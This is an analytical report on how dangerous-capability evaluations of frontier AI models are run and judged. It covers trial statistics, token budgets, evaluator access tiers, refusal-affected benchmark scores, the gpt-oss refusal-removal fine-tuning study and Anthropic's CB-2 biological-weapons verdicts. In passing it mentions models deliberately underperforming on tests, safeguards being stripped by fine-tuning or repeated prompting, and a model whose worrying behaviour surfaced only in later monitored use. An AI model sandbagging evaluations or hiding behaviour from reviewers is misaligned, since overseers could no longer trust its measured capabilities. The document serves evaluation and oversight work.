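Using long runs doesn't make the statistical evidence any cheaper. Whichever plan the evaluator tests, showing that the group has under a 5% chance of success takes about 58 trials without a success for each attempt the group can make, so it costs about 58 times the group's budget. For 100-million-token runs, that is 584 runs, again at a total of $584,000. Carrying out the group's plan just once, with ten long runs, would show very little, because ten failures can't rule out a success rate of one in four per run, which would give the group a 94% chance of at least one success. Showing only that the group is more likely to fail than to succeed takes 44 long runs without a success, or $44,000.

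### The RNA design test

Anthropic's evidence about new biological weapons includes a test with a fairly small computing budget. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences among the automated evaluations for the CB-2 threshold. For this task, Claude Mythos 5.1 could use one million tokens, a graphics processor and two hours of running time for its tools. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours.

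Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 results objected that the model's computing budget may have led the test to understate what the model could do. They estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They put the cost of a million tokens at $50 and the pay of a scientist with the relevant skills at the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour.

Those figures imply a larger gap. Two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, while a million tokens would cost at most $50, so the ratio is at least 6 to 15. IntuitionLabs, a software company serving the life sciences, gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, as $50 per million tokens written and $10 per million read. If the model mostly read, the allowance cost closer to $10 and the ratio could be as high as 75. Including the cost of the graphics processor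 would narrow the gap somewhat.

The comparison with human pay doesn't show whether the budget was too small. METR treats equal spending on people and models as a natural choice because it makes results easier to interpret, but a model might reach its best score for $10 or still be improving at $1,000. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current one. Showing how the score changes would be the most useful, because the criticism would be largely resolved if the score had stopped rising well before a million tokens.

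A stronger reason to raise the limit is that the CB-2 threshold concerns a team that might have millions of dollars. Even at $50 per million tokens, $1 million would buy 20 billion tokens, or 20,000 times what the model had in the test. Such a team would be unlikely to stop after spending $50 if it thought that spending more might help.

The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. That conclusion relied mostly on specialists who worked with the model and judged its ideas, so this test was a minor part of the evidence. But there may have been fewer than ten specialists, which limits how much their judgments can show.

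### Matching the budget to the reference actor

No budget is large enough to support claim 5, because it covers any elicitation. A budget can be large enough for claim 4, which covers only a named actor with limited money and time. The invented evaluator doesn't need to test runs of 10 billion tokens, because the group couldn't afford one at $10 per million tokens. The evaluator probably can't match a state's budget, so it should leave states out of the claim.

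McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of the curve also matters, because it indicates what people with little money could do. Fewer people could afford to do harm with a model that succeeds only at 100 million tokens than with one that succeeds at 2 million.

The evaluator should work from the price the actor would actually pay. On AISI's hacking tasks, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Help Net Security gives a median of 73.1 million tokens and the $168 cost for GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on the Zero Energy range, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the group's $10,000 would buy about 4.3 billion tokens, enough for 43 runs of 100 million instead of 10.

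Attacks also get cheaper over time. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy dropped by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's even at the same price per token. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that models with public weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, and much cheaper to run.

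All of these savings came from switching to a different model. They strongly affect how soon an attack becomes affordable, but a claim about one model version only has to allow for changes in the cost of using that version. Those changes may be small. Anthropic, for example, kept the same list price when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. But better software can reduce the number of tokens the same model needs, and if its weights are public, anyone can look for a cheaper way to run it. The invented claim lasts six months. If the evaluator thinks $10,000 could buy twice as much work from the model by then, it should test plans that use 2 billion tokens in total instead of 1 billion.

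### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Evaluators would like to predict the results of long runs from short ones, because long runs are expensive. This may be possible for tasks like AISI's hacking tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An evaluator who has measured the rate at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens could therefore plot it against the number of doublings, draw a straight line through the results and extend it.

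The line can give a success rate that is too high or too low. It has to flatten at some point, since no rate can exceed 100%, and the short runs don't show where. A model may also start to succeed suddenly once it has enough tokens to finish a long task, as happened on The Last Ones. AISI lists predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it.

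When a model fails every attempt, evaluators usually have no trend from which to estimate how it would perform with a larger budget. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the same trend held at smaller budgets, the success rate would reach zero at about 1 million tokens. An evaluator who tested the model only at or below that budget would see only failures, and nothing in the results would suggest that it could succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

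Small runs are more useful for predicting how large a budget a test needs. Suppose that the invented model solves one-hour hacking tasks with about a million tokens, and that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. Based on AISI's relationship between expert time and tokens, the attack would need roughly 8 to 20 million tokens, and perhaps several times more because individual tasks vary so much. The evaluator could have worked out from a few easy tasks, before starting the 300 runs, that a limit of 2 million tokens was too low.

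The evaluator should also record why each run ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, over 90% of the unsolved runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept repeating its answer, so a higher limit alone would have changed little. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens. If most of the 300 invented runs reached 2 million tokens while the model was still making progress, the evaluator should extend some of them before drawing conclusions about the group.

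## What each level of access allows one to conclude

An evaluator can rewrite a prompt or extend a run on its own, but it needs the developer's permission to switch off a filter, train the model further or examine the weights. These permissions make up the evaluator's access tier. They matter much more when the evaluator finds no dangerous capability than when it finds one, because people with more access might get the model to do what the evaluator could not.

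An evaluator therefore needs at least as much access as a reference actor to support a claim about that actor. The table shows the most one could conclude from a null result at each level of access, assuming that the tests, elicitation and computing budget were all good enough.

| What the evaluator has | Strongest below-threshold claim | Whom the evaluator can stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, with safeguards on | People who use the product as sold are unlikely to reach the threshold while its safeguards stay as they are | Customers who can't get round the safeguards |
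| A helpful-only model, with filters off | People who can only prompt the model and build software around it are unlikely to reach the threshold, even if they defeat the safeguards | A skilled attacker who has no way to train the model |
| The model's reasoning text and full logs as well | The same claim with better support, because the evaluator can check that the failures were real attempts | The same attacker |
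| Fine-tuning as well | People who can also train the model are unlikely to reach the threshold with up to the amount of training tested | A customer of a fine-tuning service, or someone with the weights and a small training budget |
| Full weights as well | People with their own copy are unlikely to reach the threshold with methods and resources up to the evaluator's own | A thief, or anyone who downloads an open model, if no better equipped than the evaluator |
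| More time, at any tier | The same claim, extended to people who can work for longer | An attacker whose total effort the evaluator can match |
| The developer's private information, at any tier | The same claim, checked against the developer's own results | An insider, or an attacker who has stolen the developer's documents |

Even full weights don't support claim 5, but deeper access does help an evaluator find out whether the model is holding back.

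The hypothetical evaluator has the level of access in the second row. This matches the access of the small group it considers, as long as the group can't fine-tune the model. The claim wouldn't cover someone who stole the weights.

### Numbered levels and the European code

Researchers have tried to standardise these tiers of access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) is the source of a common vocabulary for them.

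With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access is full access, including the weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, build three numbered levels on this vocabulary:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
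|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning and the option of turning filters off | Minimal, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding fine-tuning and the probability the model gives to each token | Substantial, such as a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
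| AL3 | White-box, adding full access to internal activity and control over how training works | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Papers define the access labels somewhat differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas the 2024 paper lists fine-tuning under white-box access. If a report uses only the label "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model, so listing the permissions is safer.

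Brundage et al. (2026) propose a separate scheme for auditing whole companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and uses limited private information, while AAL-2 takes months and adds material such as staff interviews. AAL-3 takes years. AAL-4 involves continuous auditing with full access to internal information, and aims to detect deception by the company. An auditor at a high level might discover that a developer left failed safety tests out of its report, which an outside tester with access only to the model could not do.

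The European code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues pick out the duties that bear on access and elicitation:

- Under Appendix 3.2, developers have to minimise the risk that tests bring out too little of the model's ability or miss deliberate underperformance.
- Appendix 3.3 requires an assessment of how well the safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them.
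- Appendix 3.4 covers information and time. Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method. For most evaluations, 20 business days is the appropriate minimum.
- For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the models' reasoning.

Charnock and colleagues infer from these duties that AL1 is the least a signatory can offer, though they accept that others may read the code differently. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Following the code is optional, because developers may show in other ways that they meet the underlying law.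 The European Commission can enforce that law from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of refusals

The most common mistake at the lowest tier is to conclude that a model lacks a capability when a safeguard kept it from answering. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, made this mistake hard to avoid. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. When a filter flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Evaluators who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal for a flagged prompt and could choose to send it on to Opus 4.8.

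| Tester | Treatment of flagged tasks | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers, on about 8% of tasks, towards Fable 5's score | The product with its substitute |
| Vals AI | Published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted refusals as failures | The product with and without its substitute |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those on which Opus 4.8 took over | Fable 5 on unflagged tasks, and the product on all of them |
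| ARC Prize Foundation | Ran no verified test, because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days | Nothing |

Having Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused hardly affected Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with the substitute and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the substitute, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%. The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly.

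Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do. If a model answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, its score without refusals would satisfy

$$c \le \text{score without refusals} \le c + r.$$

On GPQA Diamond, that allows any score from 56% to at least 93%. The model's true score is probably near the top of this range, since a weaker model got most of the refused questions right. But Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, which are subjects a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure. There, *c* is close to 0 and *r* is close to 1, so the test shows almost nothing about the model's ability.

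Dropping the flagged tasks from the score doesn't solve the problem, because the filters didn't choose them at random. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. That figure is little evidence of how well it would do on the tasks its filters flagged as biology or cybersecurity.

All these scores can be useful to a customer, who wants to know what the product will do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score taken without the filters would describe a version the public can't reach. Most customers can't reach it, but a claim that the model is below the threshold has to cover people who get round the filters, so it needs a test of the helpful-only model. A claim that relies on the filters also needs a date, since Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

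Evaluators may not notice the switch between models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

### How often papers leave out the settings

The Fable 5 testers at least explained their scoring. *Frontier Lag*, whose criticism of academic research came up earlier, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The auditors could also read the full text of about 4,800 papers, and found that:

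- 18.4% gave the date of the tests.
- Of those on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on.
- Of those on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any.
- Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.18%, reported every setting that applied.

A paper may not even name the model it tested. For 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the auditors recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the main model, but only 174 of these papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The auditors assumed that this meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of these papers may have tested a much better model.

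A reader who sees "AI cannot do this" in an abstract usually can't tell which access, settings or model produced the failure. The auditors expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the best available, but found no significant difference, so the audit doesn't show that this problem is worse for null results. The audit covered ordinary professional tasks, and an AI model extracted most of the data, so the percentages may not apply to developers' safety reports.

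### What a tester can do in a week

METR's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows how a short testing period limits the result. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in a limited window in March 2026 and estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the result couldn't have placed the model below a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

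Extra time alone might not have narrowed it much. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR would have needed longer tasks, which take time to build and test on people.

METR normally needs at least one to two weeks for this kind of evaluation, even with its tasks ready. Staff first set up access and fix problems with the connection, then use a small set of practice tasks to choose software for the model. They run the model six times on each of the main tasks, which takes about 1,000 runs. These could finish in a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repairs, so METR often has to restart them. Afterwards, people check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. A tester with only a week may have to skip the repairs and checks needed to tell a real failure by the model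 from a faulty set-up.

Time also limited another outside test of Mythos Preview. Researchers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. According to Anthropic, it rediscovered four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. It missed the fifth partly because of its own weaknesses, including poor judgment of its ideas. But the experiments were also slow, and the testers had time for only a limited number, so Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound.

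Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research, which is roughly the ability to compress two years of progress into one. It relied mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, which gave them much longer to observe it than any outsider had, and it was less confident in the conclusion than for any earlier model. It argued in part that human researchers, without much help from AI, had made the advances behind the model's unusually large improvement. Anthropic couldn't support this publicly because the details were sensitive, so it gave outside reviewers more information, which was more useful for judging this claim than any amount of access to the model.

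Other testers have had similarly little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or build software to suit the model. But longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

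A short review can also miss a model's propensities. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use.

Twenty business days is also short compared with the time an attacker might have. An evaluator with one month would need nine equally skilled people to match the hypothetical group's nine months of work. Some of that work can't be divided among them, such as learning from one long run before planning the next.

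### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets the highest tier of access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them, and that the developer can never withdraw the model. If an evaluation found no dangerous capability only because the model refused, the result would be worthless. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after being asked again a few times.

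Open weights can also let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, the hypothetical group's $10,000 would buy about 8,400 runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro is worse at hacking than those Claude models, but an evaluator would have to consider far more attempts.

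Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tried to account for what determined users could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They used OpenAI's best internal techniques for this fine-tuning, which is among the strongest methods of elicitation.

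| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What they trained for | Answering biology questions with the help of web browsing | Solving capture-the-flag puzzles |
| Main comparisons | OpenAI o3, three other open models and, where available, human experts | OpenAI o3 |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the others | Never better |
| Other results | Generally the best open model, often by a small margin, but below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints |

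Refusals can hide a high level of capability. In one biology test, the public version of the model scored zero on a set of long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate level of human experts.

In biology, OpenAI labels a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them. Both findings supported the decision to publish the weights.

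Wallace and colleagues are unusually clear about the actor they simulated, who has strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They could not simulate a better-funded state or company. OpenAI's threat model left out a case that METR (2025) describes in its review of the study's methods, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. The team also could not test training methods that nobody had yet invented, and the weights will still be available when someone invents them.

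The comparison with o3 is fairly cautious in one respect, because the researchers gave special training only to gpt-oss. But it carries over any mistake in OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. That judgment was close in biology. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four evaluations, so the judgment depended heavily on the fourth.

The hacking result has its own weakness. All the models scored zero on the simulated networks when given no hints, and no human had tried these networks, although the researchers expected a professional to succeed. Many failures across the hacking tests came from general faults, such as using time poorly or stopping too soon, which better software might correct. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that their software was simple, and that further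 training on the biological material OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the biology scores.

For this review, METR examined the plans, an early draft and transcripts from a related model, but did not test gpt-oss itself. It made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One recommendation led to the discovery that an earlier version of a biology test had overstated performance, an error that someone with access only to the model could easily have missed.

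OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3, but can't check how far either model was from those thresholds.

### Why developers restrict access

For most models, outside testers depend on whatever access the developer is willing to give. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several leading companies have voluntarily let outsiders test models before release.

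Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues explain that the probabilities a model gives to each token can reveal its size and design, so even grey-box access may expose trade secrets. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model to plan an attack, or accidentally leak a way around the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff with security experience, who may be scarce.

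Technical measures can address much of the security risk of giving evaluators deeper access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues add measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor opens, and visits to the developer's site. They think developers could offer AL2 now. They are less confident about AL3, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model. Some of the tools that would make AL3 safe are still slow or awkward to use on large models.

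Confidentiality agreements protect secrets but make evaluators somewhat less independent. METR had to submit its gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval, and it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to give Anthropic its private questions.

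Security researchers are working on access terms that developers and outside evaluators could both accept, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a task force's work on the problem. Until such terms are common, a developer may have good reason to refuse to let an outside evaluator fine-tune its model, but the evaluator's null result then can't cover attackers who can fine-tune it.

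## Reaching a verdict and saying how long it holds

An evaluator who couldn't fine-tune a model, or had only a week with it, may still have to report whether the model has crossed a threshold. There are three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the threshold | Genuine successes on work about as hard as the threshold describes, at the required reliability, with resources the reference actor could have | The tasks, the success rate and any help the model received |
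| The model is below the threshold for a stated actor and period | Failures on tests that a model at the threshold would probably have passed, with access, elicitation and computing at least equal to the actor's, and a margin for improvements during the period | The actor, the period and every assumption |
| Undetermined | Anything less than either of these | What is missing, and what it would take to get it |

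For some thresholds, even the first verdict relies on proxy tasks and on experts' judgment of how closely those tasks resemble the real ones.

An evaluator can return a verdict of "undetermined" and still think one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose it has tested a helpful-only model thoroughly but has not fine-tuned it, and the threshold concerns a group that could do so. The evaluator might estimate a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold. That estimate is worth publishing as an opinion, but the verdict should still be "undetermined" because the estimate comes mostly from experience with other models.

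### Who has to prove what

The consequences of an undetermined verdict depend on who bears the burden of proof. If somebody has to show that a model is dangerous before the developer adds protections, an inconclusive test leads to no new protections, and the developer can benefit from testing badly. If the developer instead has to show that the model is below the threshold, an inconclusive test leads to more protections, so the developer has a reason to run a better one.

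Anthropic adopted the second rule in the version of its policy that took effect on 14 May 2025. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released later that month. The threshold resembled today's CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met it, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Gentic.news notes that the company turned on its ASL-3 protections despite the uncertainty. These guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers.

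Even with this precaution, Anthropic still had to defend an upper bound, because the same policy requires a developer that upgrades its protections to confirm that the model doesn't need the next level, ASL-4. For weapons, that depended on whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A developer that treats a model as over one threshold therefore has to show that it is below the next, where the evidence may be just as unclear.

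How much doubt should be enough to add protections depends on how bad each mistake would be, as does the number of clean trials a regulator should want. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is a hundred times as bad as protecting a harmless one, even a 1% chance of danger justifies protections, so a model that is "probably below the threshold" may still need them.

The version of Anthropic's policy effective from July 2026 relies less on ruling thresholds in or out. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument about risk instead. For a model at CB-2, the argument would be that using the product or stealing the weights would not make threat actors significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had already moved in this direction on the risk of sabotage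 by its own models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on that risk for every clearly more capable model, so that it would not rely on threshold assessments alone.

The newer approach doesn't require a yes-or-no answer when the evidence is ambiguous, but outsiders will find it harder to check. Under the 2025 rule, they could ask whether Anthropic had shown that the model was below the threshold and, if not, whether the protections were on. Now they have to judge a long argument. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree about what makes a good one, and would like third parties to decide. It also presents making a strong argument as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow if competitors don't.

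Another criticism, from gentic.news, is that verdicts are biased towards "not crossed" because capability is hard to measure. The site suggests intermediate warning levels. These would help because a success can prove that a model has reached a lower level, whereas showing that it hasn't reached the top one takes a much longer argument. A developer would still have to decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the warning level.

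### Three verdicts on CB-2

Anthropic still gives a yes-or-no answer on CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The answer was no for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

For each model, the evidence included an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write a research plan with the model's help. For the first two models, each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models and had to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. The task was beneficial, but it required some of the same skills as designing a weapon. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and from passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card for Mythos 5.2.

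| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Protecting rice | Protecting rice | One scenario on viruses that infect bacteria, another on rare earths |
| Size | 3 specialist and 3 generalist teams | 2 specialist and 3 generalist teams | 16 participants in each scenario |
| Who did better | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialists, by a small margin | A specialist team wrote the best report |
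| Graders' estimate of the work needed without the model | 40–95 working days | – | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible without the model | – | 7 of 9 | 27 of 32 |

Anthropic put Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2 and called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The exercise was Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have crossed it. If general biologists with access to the model can match specialists, the model may be replacing the scarce expertise that CB-2 concerns. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model also described it as the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

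Six teams are too few to establish much, though. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result is consistent with equal ability, which is the worrying possibility, but also with a modest specialist advantage offset by luck.

With Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This null result suggests danger rather than safety, but five teams are too few to show that specialists no longer have an advantage.

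Despite these signs, Anthropic considered two weaknesses disqualifying. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its strategic judgment was poor. For example, it sometimes carried out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five three-person teams tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it did not know whether they would work.

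Anthropic also gave two broader reasons. AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting a model's best scientific work takes expertise in both the science and the model. The second reason is weak here because this threshold concerns a well-funded team, which could hire someone who knows how to use the model.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published experts' ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, and the third gave it a 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4, the score closest to what CB-2 describes.

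These ratings came from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the released model, but said the difference between the two versions modestly reduced its confidence.

Mythos 5.2 saved the teams a lot of work, but on plans that graders thought unlikely to succeed. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, nearly 80% more than for reports written with Opus 5.5. None of the Mythos 5.2 reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though the teams' trouble with their tools may have lowered the scores. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were when they were minor variations on existing work.

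### Which criticisms the verdict survives

The reviewers who criticised the token budget of the RNA test also objected that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended too heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. By the zero-success bound, if nine experts all decline to give a model the top score, up to 28% of similar experts might still give it. With three experts, the figure rises to 63%. An expert who would have given the top score might also have been the one who knew how to get the most out of the model.

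They also complained that nobody outside Anthropic had assessed the chemical and biological case using its private evidence. Frontier Design Group did work with Anthropic on the rice exercise, which independent experts graded. METR also tested Mythos 5.1, but for its ability to automate AI research, and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold.

Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before release. That is more outside testing than the complaint might suggest, but testing a model is different from reviewing the whole argument for a verdict. The reviewers wanted an assessor who could see all the private data behind the verdict and ask follow-up questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

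Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic set marks in advance for its automated CB-2 tests. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower of two marks on the RNA task by beating the 75th percentile of human participants. It also passed the only mark on a test of whether altered virus shells would assemble properly. But Anthropic regards both abilities as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It gave more weight to the expert exercises, for which it published no score that would have changed its conclusion.

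This is the most serious of the three criticisms, because without such a score a developer can explain away each improvement. For example, Anthropic could have announced that it would change its verdict to "undetermined" if any generalist team's plan scored above 5 for feasibility. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could see whether the company kept to it.

The reviewers and Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the models they examined were probably below CB-2. Their agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, since they were looking for faults, but it is not an independent test because they were mostly judging evidence Anthropic had published.

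The verdict also depends on the threshold's wording. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors. That could have put the model over the CB-2 threshold on a literal reading of the wording Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier.

For Mythos 5, "undetermined" would have described the evidence better than "below". The model was near the threshold, and Anthropic expected that better software and prompts could fix some of its weaknesses. Under the 2025 rule, the company would have had to show that such ordinary improvements were unlikely to take the model over the threshold.

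The case for "below" is stronger for the later models. Weak ideas and poor judgment persisted through three models in five months, and Mythos 5.1 still lacked new ideas even after users worked hard to get around the problem.

The choice of verdict mattered more for security than for the biology filters, which Anthropic extended to Mythos-class models anyway. The company recommends that developers protect a CB-2 model from theft, even by well-resourced attackers. In June, it thought a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected capabilities.

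### How long a verdict lasts

Anthropic's conclusions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 have no end date. A model's weights stay the same after a test, but people keep finding better ways to use the model, so a correct verdict may be wrong six months later.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. For each, they estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most matched a more than fivefold increase, and some a more than twentyfold one. When a technique required fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

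Those estimates cover individual techniques on benchmarks of the time, and an evaluator can't simply multiply them together. In 2026, AISI increased the leading models' time horizon roughly sevenfold by raising the token limit on its hacking tests, without new techniques or retraining.

A safety margin has to cover two things: the elicitation gap on the day of the test, and the gains that people will make before the next test can take effect. Suppose that a test puts the model at level *s*, that the best elicitation available today would multiply this by *g*, and that better elicitation doubles performance every *T* months. The model then reaches the dangerous level, *D*, after

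$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{D}{g\,s}$$

months. In an invented case, attacks become dangerous at a time horizon of 20 hours, the current gap is a factor of two, and performance doubles every 12 months. The developer needs two months to put new protections in place.

| Invented case: horizon measured in the test | Horizon with today's best elicitation | Time until it reaches 20 hours | When the developer needs a new verdict |
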